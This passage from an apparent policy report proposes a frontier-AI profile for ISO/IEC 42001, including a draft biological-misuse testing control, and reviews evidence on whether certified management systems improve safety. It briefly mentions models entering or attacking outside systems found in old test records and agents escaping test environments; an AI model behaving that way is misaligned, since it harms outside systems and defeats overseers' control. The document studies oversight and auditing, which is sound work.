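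Singapore's proposed international testing standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, would cover benchmarks and red teaming for generative AI, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026). It could supply test methods for a profile, but standard test methods do not determine which results are too dangerous. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *New Work Item Proposal*, for guidance on generative AI risks, identifies a gap in responsibility and argues that it is inefficient to hold a company responsible for a risk at a stage it cannot control.

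The European standards bodies are writing standards for high-risk systems. The European Commission's request for these standards, which include the quality-management standard of July 2026, ties the requirements to a system's intended purpose. A frontier profile based on them would therefore start with the same difficulty as ISO/IEC 42001.

### A draft control for biological misuse

A profile has to specify details that most of these documents leave open. The illustrative control below uses the kind of laboratory trial that Alder and Birch ran with novices. No standards body has proposed this control, and its numbers are examples.

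| Part | Text of the control | What an ordinary auditor can check | What a technical evaluator must judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The developer applies this control before it gives a new general-purpose model to customers, the public or staff outside the testing team. It repeats the control every six months, and whenever new training or tools raise the model's score on a written biology test by five points | Dates of access, training and tests | Whether the written test would reveal a dangerous gain |
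| Evaluation | The developer runs the trial with a version of the model that rarely refuses. An outside biosecurity group approves the tasks and the plan beforehand. If the developer intends to publish the weights, it also tests a version fine-tuned for biology. It may skip the trial if the group confirms in writing that the model is weaker in biology than one that has passed | The signed plan, its date and the number of volunteers | Whether the tasks resemble the hard steps of an attack, and whether the testers brought out all the model could do |
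| Threshold | The developer treats the model as dangerous unless the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the rise in novices' success rate is below 15 percentage points | The arithmetic | Whether a smaller rise on these tasks means little danger |
| Required action | The developer keeps a dangerous model within the testing team until the outside group has attacked its safeguards and found that novices using the safeguarded model stay below the threshold. It does not publish the weights. Nobody may accept the remaining risk on the ground that an attack is unlikely | Access logs, and the order of report, approval and release | Whether the attempts to defeat the safeguards were skilled and thorough |
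| Evidence for the auditor | The developer keeps the plan, each volunteer's anonymised results, the group's unedited report, a list of everyone with access, and the signed decision | Whether the file is complete and matches the original records | Whether the results support the report |
| Owner | The head of safety can block a release and does not report to the head of product. A board committee reviews each decision | Minutes, interviews and the organisation chart | Nothing |

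The control also needs a rule that a developer of general-purpose models may not exclude it on the grounds that the developer's own risk assessment found no need for it. Without that rule, Birch could still leave the control out.

The wording of the threshold matters as much as the number. Birch's trial found a rise of 25 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 8 to 42 points, so the model counts as dangerous under the control. If Birch had recruited ten people for each group instead of 40, and one had succeeded without the model and four with it, the interval would have run from about minus 6 to 66 points. If the control prohibited release only after clear evidence of harmful help, Birch could pass by running a trial too small to detect it.

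The draft puts the burden of proof on the developer instead. A tiny trial cannot rule out a rise of 15 percentage points in novices' success rate, so the model stays within the testing team. If a model gives no help at all and a tenth of novices succeed unaided, the developer would need about 60 people in each group for a four-in-five chance of passing. Such trials are expensive, but the requirement gives developers a reason to make them large enough to be informative.

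An ordinary auditor can enforce some requirements of a frontier profile by checking dates. If the biosecurity group signed the plan for a trial a week after the trial began, the auditor can record a nonconformity without knowing any biology. The auditor can do the same if the developer released a model on Monday and didn't finish the report due before release until Thursday.

The auditor would probably miss a badly chosen task, though a biologist might spot it at once. If the task is so easy that nearly everyone succeeds unaided, or so hard that nobody succeeds, people with and without the model will score about the same and the model will look harmless. The auditor would therefore have to rely on the evaluator's report, as a financial auditor may rely on a surveyor to value a building. Some of the evaluators could come from government. NIST (2026) describes voluntary agreements with frontier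 developers that give it access to models before release for national security tests.

### Objections to writing a profile

Reaching consensus on a standard takes time. The Commission adopted its request for AI standards in May 2023, according to the Joint Research Centre, its research arm, and the quality-management standard arrived more than three years later. By October 2025, delays had led the European standards bodies to ask for a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

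A smaller group of countries might move faster. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) considers a group made up of the signatories of the Seoul Declaration, a 2024 statement on AI safety. It rates such a group high on responsiveness and expertise but low on legitimacy, and suggests that it could work on safety thresholds for frontier models. With a profile, ISO and IEC's AI subcommittee, which has a much broader membership, could agree on the duty to test and to stop, while a smaller group maintains the tests.

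NIST is trying another way to save time, by writing a thorough draft before a standards body takes over. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation* (2026) reports that the first of these drafts, on how to document datasets and models, came out in July. Documentation is a much less contentious subject than when to withhold a product.

Industry influence is harder to deal with. The INCITS framework draws on the risk management processes that leading developers have published, according to ANSI's *Accelerating the Digital Economy through AI and Quantum* (2026). Campos and colleagues found that such policies lacked a well-defined risk tolerance, so a standard based only on existing practice would lack one too. In Europe, a complaint to the European Ombudsman followed questions about transparency at the standards bodies and the range of experts on their AI committee.

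Developers should help write the standard because they know the most about their models, and a standard written without them might demand tests that don't work. Having someone else approve the limits is a better safeguard than excluding developers. Campos and colleagues think regulators should in principle set the risk tolerance through a democratic process, as the US aviation authority does for catastrophic failures in aircraft.

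Competent auditors are scarce, but the shortage may be manageable. Only a small number of companies train frontier models, so a profile would need a few teams of specialists rather than thousands of retrained auditors. The draft control also divides the work so that these specialists don't have to check minutes and training records. Keeping them independent could become the bigger problem, since frontier developers want to hire people who can test frontier models.

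Finally, a profile might fix its limits too early. Nobody has evidence that a rise of 14 points in the draft trial is safe and one of 16 is not, and a developer could treat a rise of 14 as a mark of approval. A yearly review would help, provided the old limit stayed in force until a new one replaced it. If the old limit expired before then, developers would gain from delaying the review.

### Overlay, extension or separate standard

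Profiles can have different legal and commercial force, depending on who publishes them and whether an auditor can certify against them.

| | Voluntary overlay | Certifiable extension | Separate frontier standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | The Berkeley profile, if a developer adopted it | ISO/IEC 27701 from 2019 to 2025 | INCITS 594 |
| Link to ISO/IEC 42001 | The developer brings it in through clause 4.2 or 6.1.3 | It changes and adds to the clauses | None needed |
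| Who can produce it | Anyone | In practice, ISO and IEC | A national or international standards body |
| What customers can see | Possibly nothing, if the Statement of Applicability is private | The extension's name on a certificate | A separate certificate, if the standard contains requirements |
| What Birch could do | Leave it out, or adopt only the easy controls | Keep its basic certificate and decline the extension | Decline it |

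Birch can refuse all three unless a law or a customer requires them. With the extension, a buyer could at least see the refusal by comparing Alder's certificate with Birch's. The extension could also correct two clauses that an overlay has to work around. It could require the scope under clause 4.3 to include training, evaluations and internal deployment, and it could prohibit risk criteria under which a catastrophic risk is always acceptable if its likelihood is low.

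A separate standard could do the same before ISO/IEC 42001 is revised. But it would need its own rules on competence, internal audit and correction, or developers would have a list of tests but no management system for carrying them out. If INCITS 594 turns out to contain only guidance, nobody will be able to certify a developer against it.

An extension looks like the best design, but an overlay is the only one of the three that developers could adopt now. They could start with an overlay and still move to an extension later. A large buyer could put an overlay such as the draft control into its contracts next year, and a committee could later drop the parts that failed and turn the rest into requirements.

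Any certifiable version would also need new rules for auditors. ISO and IEC published special requirements for auditors of ISO/IEC 27701 in 2021, two years after the extension. A frontier extension would need its auditor rules sooner. Under the present rules, a certification body could audit Birch once a year with a team that includes no biologist, and the draft control would then depend on evidence that none of the auditors could judge.

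## Do certified management systems change what organisations do?

A frontier profile would add tests and limits to the management cycle of ISO/IEC 42001, so the profile's value depends partly on whether that cycle changes how people work. Defenders of the standard can argue that it does, because the standard requires things that most companies' safety frameworks leave vague, such as enough resources and regular internal audits. Researchers have checked whether organisations certified to similar, older standards for workplace safety, quality and the environment behave differently.

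Comparing certified companies with uncertified ones is difficult because companies choose whether to certify, which can create a selection effect. If well-run factories are more likely to seek certification, certified factories will have fewer accidents than others even if certification does nothing.

### Injuries at certified workplaces

OHSAS 18001 was a standard for managing health and safety at work, and ISO later based ISO 45001 on it. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined records from some of the largest certification bodies from 1995 to 2016 with US government data on injuries at individual workplaces. It found a selection effect, meaning that the standard attracted workplaces that already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones.

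To estimate the effect of certification, researchers matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how the number of injuries and illnesses changed in each group. Certification reduced injuries and illnesses by an estimated 20 per cent. Cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties fell by 24 per cent.

An invented example shows why the matching matters. Suppose certified workplaces go from 10 injuries a year to 7.2, while similar uncertified workplaces go from 10 to 9. Certification has prevented 1.8 injuries, or 20 per cent of the 9 that would otherwise have happened. If the average uncertified workplace has 12 injuries, a customer who compared 7.2 with 12 would credit certification with preventing 4.8.

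The method can't rule out every other explanation. A new manager who cares about safety might apply for a certificate and buy better machine guards in the same year, and the guards might account for most of the improvement. Employers also report their own injuries, so a change in how carefully they keep records could look like a change in safety. Still, this is probably the best evidence that a certified management system can prevent harm.

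*OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) also found better safety after certification, at 211 manufacturers listed on US stock markets. The gains were larger at companies whose operations were complex and tightly coupled, meaning that trouble in one part spreads quickly to others. That is mildly encouraging for frontier developers, whose training, testing and security systems depend heavily on one another.

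The results for ISO 9001, the quality standard, are weaker on safety. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared nearly 1,000 companies in California, made up of adopters and a matched group of non-adopters. Adopters' injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of their injuries did not. Adopters were also far less likely to go out of business.

A quality standard is not designed to prevent injuries, so a small effect is unsurprising. The two studies used different companies and methods, but together they suggest that a management system mainly improves the outcomes an organisation chooses to target. If a frontier developer chooses to target accurate answers for customers, certification may well improve accuracy but do little about dangerous capabilities.

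### Pollution and the law under ISO 14001

ISO 14001, the environmental standard, has produced more disagreement. Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied 3,709 American facilities subject to air pollution law, 151 of which were certified by the end of 2001. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed each facility as breaking the rules.

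Certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4 per cent of the time and the others 12.5 per cent, a difference of about four days a year. After adjusting for the kinds of facilities that sought certificates, Potoski and Prakash estimated that certification itself reduced the time out of compliance by about seven percentage points, or 25 days a year.

The adjustment raised the estimate because the facilities most likely to certify were those that had been out of compliance about half the time in 1995 and 1996. Facilities with a perfect record in those years were about as unlikely to certify as those that had broken the rules throughout. Frequent inspections also made certification more likely. Many certified facilities therefore had more to put right than a simple comparison accounts for.

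The adjustment changes the estimate from four days a year to 25, so it deserves some suspicion. Potoski and Prakash first estimated each facility's chance of certifying from its emissions, inspections, past violations, size and surroundings, then used the result to correct the comparison. They assumed that emissions affect compliance only by influencing the decision to certify. They argue that the law mostly prescribes equipment and paperwork rather than amounts of pollution, and they report that the finding did not depend on this assumption. But without it, the correction relies on an assumption about the statistical distribution of unmeasured factors. The estimate is also imprecise, since its standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 4 to 52 days a year.

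Studies disagree on whether certified facilities pollute less, which is a separate question from whether they obey pollution law. Potoski and Prakash's *Covenants with weak swords* (2005), another study of more than 3,000 American facilities, found that certified facilities reduced their emissions more than others did, even after similar adjustments. However, Nemati, Zheng and Hu's *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance* lists four studies, published between 2005 and 2015, that found no relationship between the standard and environmental performance. The paper suggests that some heavy polluters may certify to relieve public pressure and attract fewer inspections. Potoski and Prakash's *Do Voluntary Programs Reduce Pollution?* (2013) accepted that the question was still open.

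Potoski and Prakash conjecture that compliance improved because internal procedures catch violations that come from ignorance and outside audits discourage deliberate ones. They do not claim that ISO 14001 would work if the law behind it were weaker.

### Certificates that change little

ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security standard, would make the best comparison with ISO/IEC 42001, but no sound study seems to have measured whether certified companies suffer fewer security breaches. *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* examined 111 announcements by companies that had gained the certificate and found that their share prices rose more than expected. Investors may have thought that certification would reduce breaches, or simply that it would bring in more customers.

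Breaches are also hard to count. A company that starts monitoring its networks properly will discover intrusions it used to miss, so its recorded breaches may rise even though its security has improved. The same problem would affect a count of AI incidents. Anthropic found four cases of its models entering or attacking outside systems only after it searched old test records, and a developer that never searched would have reported none.

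Some companies get certified for the sake of their reputation. Their staff write the procedures and produce the right documents for the auditor's visit but otherwise work much as before, a practice specialists call decoupling. At facilities certified to ISO 14001, environmental performance depends on how thoroughly staff put the standard into practice, which the certificate does not show. An average improvement can therefore hide the difference between organisations that changed a great deal and those that barely changed.

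South Africa's National Occupational Safety Association (NOSA) awarded workplaces up to five stars for managing safety. A workplace earned five stars if it scored at least 91 per cent in an audit of about 300 components and had no more than one disabling incident per 200,000 hours of work, roughly a year's work for 100 people. Some components were quite specific, such as a rule that a stack of goods could be no taller than three times the shortest side of its base.

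Hedlund (2014), in *The relationship between the implementation of voluntary Five-Star occupational health and safety*, found that companies in the scheme had fewer fatal and permanently disabling injuries between 1997 and 1999 than manufacturers in general, and that companies with more stars had fewer still. Part of the link between stars and injuries is automatic, because the rating took disabling incidents into account. Hedlund found some evidence that companies with poor attitudes to safety could deceive the auditors, and he suspected that unsafe companies stopped their audits after a bad year. He still thought policymakers might reasonably support such schemes, as long as they did not use them in place of enforcement.

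### The PIP breast implants

Deception can also defeat audits that the law requires. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants. It needed approval from a "notified body", an organisation designated to check medical devices, to sell them in the EU by the route it chose, and it appointed the German firm TÜV Rheinland.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) sets out what the law required of a notified body. It had to:

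- audit the manufacturer's quality system, with at least one team member who had assessed the technology before
- inspect the manufacturer's premises
- examine the documents describing the product's design
- return periodically to check that the manufacturer was applying the approved system

TÜV Rheinland could visit PIP unannounced, ask for tests and demand any information it could show it needed. It visited eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants.

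In 2010 the French authorities established that PIP had used industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards. Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008, had them removed in 2012. She sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that the delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using an approved silicone.

Two German courts rejected her claim. The appeal court held that regular, announced visits were enough when nothing had aroused suspicion, and that TÜV Rheinland's work was not meant to protect patients. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU court what the directive required.

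Unlike the appeal court, the EU court held that a notified body is involved to protect the people who use the devices. But it also held that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read business records. It must act with due diligence, and if there is evidence that a device may not comply, it must take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations.

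The ruling did not settle whether TÜV Rheinland was at fault. The national court decides the dispute, and national law determines when a notified body is liable to patients (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice delivers its judgment in the case*, 2017).

The duty to investigate further therefore starts once there is evidence of a problem. If Schmitt was right about the invoices, the evidence was in documents that TÜV Rheinland had no general duty to examine. An auditor can follow such a rule for ten years and learn very little about what a factory buys.

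Auditors working to ISO/IEC 42001 are better placed in one respect, because ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires them to review records. But they review only a sample, and what they find depends heavily on which records they choose. Suppose a developer's report states that its testers removed a model's refusals before testing whether it would help with biological weapons. The report is like PIP's description of its implants, and the saved outputs and computing logs are like the invoices. An auditor who compares the report with the logs could discover that the testers had used the ordinary public model.

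In other respects the PIP audits were stronger than ISO/IEC 42001 audits. TÜV Rheinland had to examine the product's design and include someone who had assessed the technology before, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 certification body need not test a frontier model or send anyone who knows how to test one. One scandal isn't enough to estimate how often such audits fail, but it shows that a maker of dangerous products can pass them for a decade.

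### From frequent harms to rare ones

The injury studies work because injuries are common enough that researchers can follow many workplaces, count the cases each year and detect a change of 20 per cent. The worst harms from frontier models, however, may be rare, very large and unlike anything that has happened before.

If uncertified frontier developers each had a catastrophic incident once every ten years on average, and certification prevented a fifth of these incidents, the benefit would be worth having. But researchers comparing ten certified developers with ten uncertified ones would need about 350 years of records to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, so they could not demonstrate the benefit by counting catastrophes.

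Developers could count lesser failures instead, such as agents that leave their test environments. This helps only if the lesser failures and the catastrophes have similar causes. Hedlund describes earlier research by Eisner and Leger on South African mines with the top rating in a similar scheme. They found that injury rates fell at these mines but fatality rates stayed the same. Eisner and Leger thought it more likely that the scheme had encouraged mines to under-report injuries than that the mines had become safer. A public inquiry in 1995 found that very large disasters had continued at highly rated mines, and saw "no basis for encouraging the adoption of these systems".

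The example of the mines is a reason not to judge a frontier developer by a falling number of minor incidents. It does not show that management systems are useless against disasters, since nobody knows how many disasters would have happened without them.

Organisations also use management systems to learn from repeated failures. A factory with 50 hand injuries in a year can find out which machine causes them, fix it and see whether the number falls. An AI developer may get no smaller warning before its model helps somebody cause an epidemic. The standard handles correction after a failure well, but in this case correction would come too late.

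The older evidence is more relevant to the ordinary mistakes that can precede a disaster, such as OpenAI's mishandled warning about its agents and Anthropic's misunderstanding with its testing partner. These were failures of communication and checking, like those behind many industrial accidents. It is reasonable to expect a properly used management system to prevent some such failures.

Potoski and Prakash's results also suggest that certification works better when there is a clear outside rule to obey. The reporting deadlines in the EU Code of Practice are such rules. No comparable rule sets how dangerous a model may be before its developer has to withhold it, so the procedures have fewer requirements to help the developer meet.

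### What is known about ISO/IEC 42001 itself

No published study seems to have measured whether ISO/IEC 42001 makes an organisation's AI safer, partly because the standard is new. It has existed for less than three years, and many of its certificates are much newer. By comparison, ISO launched its environmental standard in 1996, and Potoski and Prakash published their first results on American facilities about nine years later.

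Certified companies' publications do not fill the gap. IBM and Microsoft reported clean audits, but these do not show what either company did differently afterwards, or whether it would have made the same changes anyway.

A proper study of ordinary users of AI would be feasible. Viswanathan and colleagues obtained their data from certification bodies, and researchers could ask the firms that audit AI management systems for similar data. They could then follow companies that use AI to rank job applicants, for example, and see whether the unjustified gap between men's and women's scores shrinks more at certified companies than at similar uncertified ones.

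Frontier developers are too few for that, but each could be compared with its own past. Staff could stage an escape by an agent and time how long their colleagues take to notice and stop it. They could also record how often the company finishes a risk assessment before it releases a model. These measures would show whether the procedures had changed anybody's behaviour, but would reveal little about the size of the worst risks. The first measurement has to come from before certification, which for Anthropic means before January 2025, so researchers would depend on whatever the company's older records contain.
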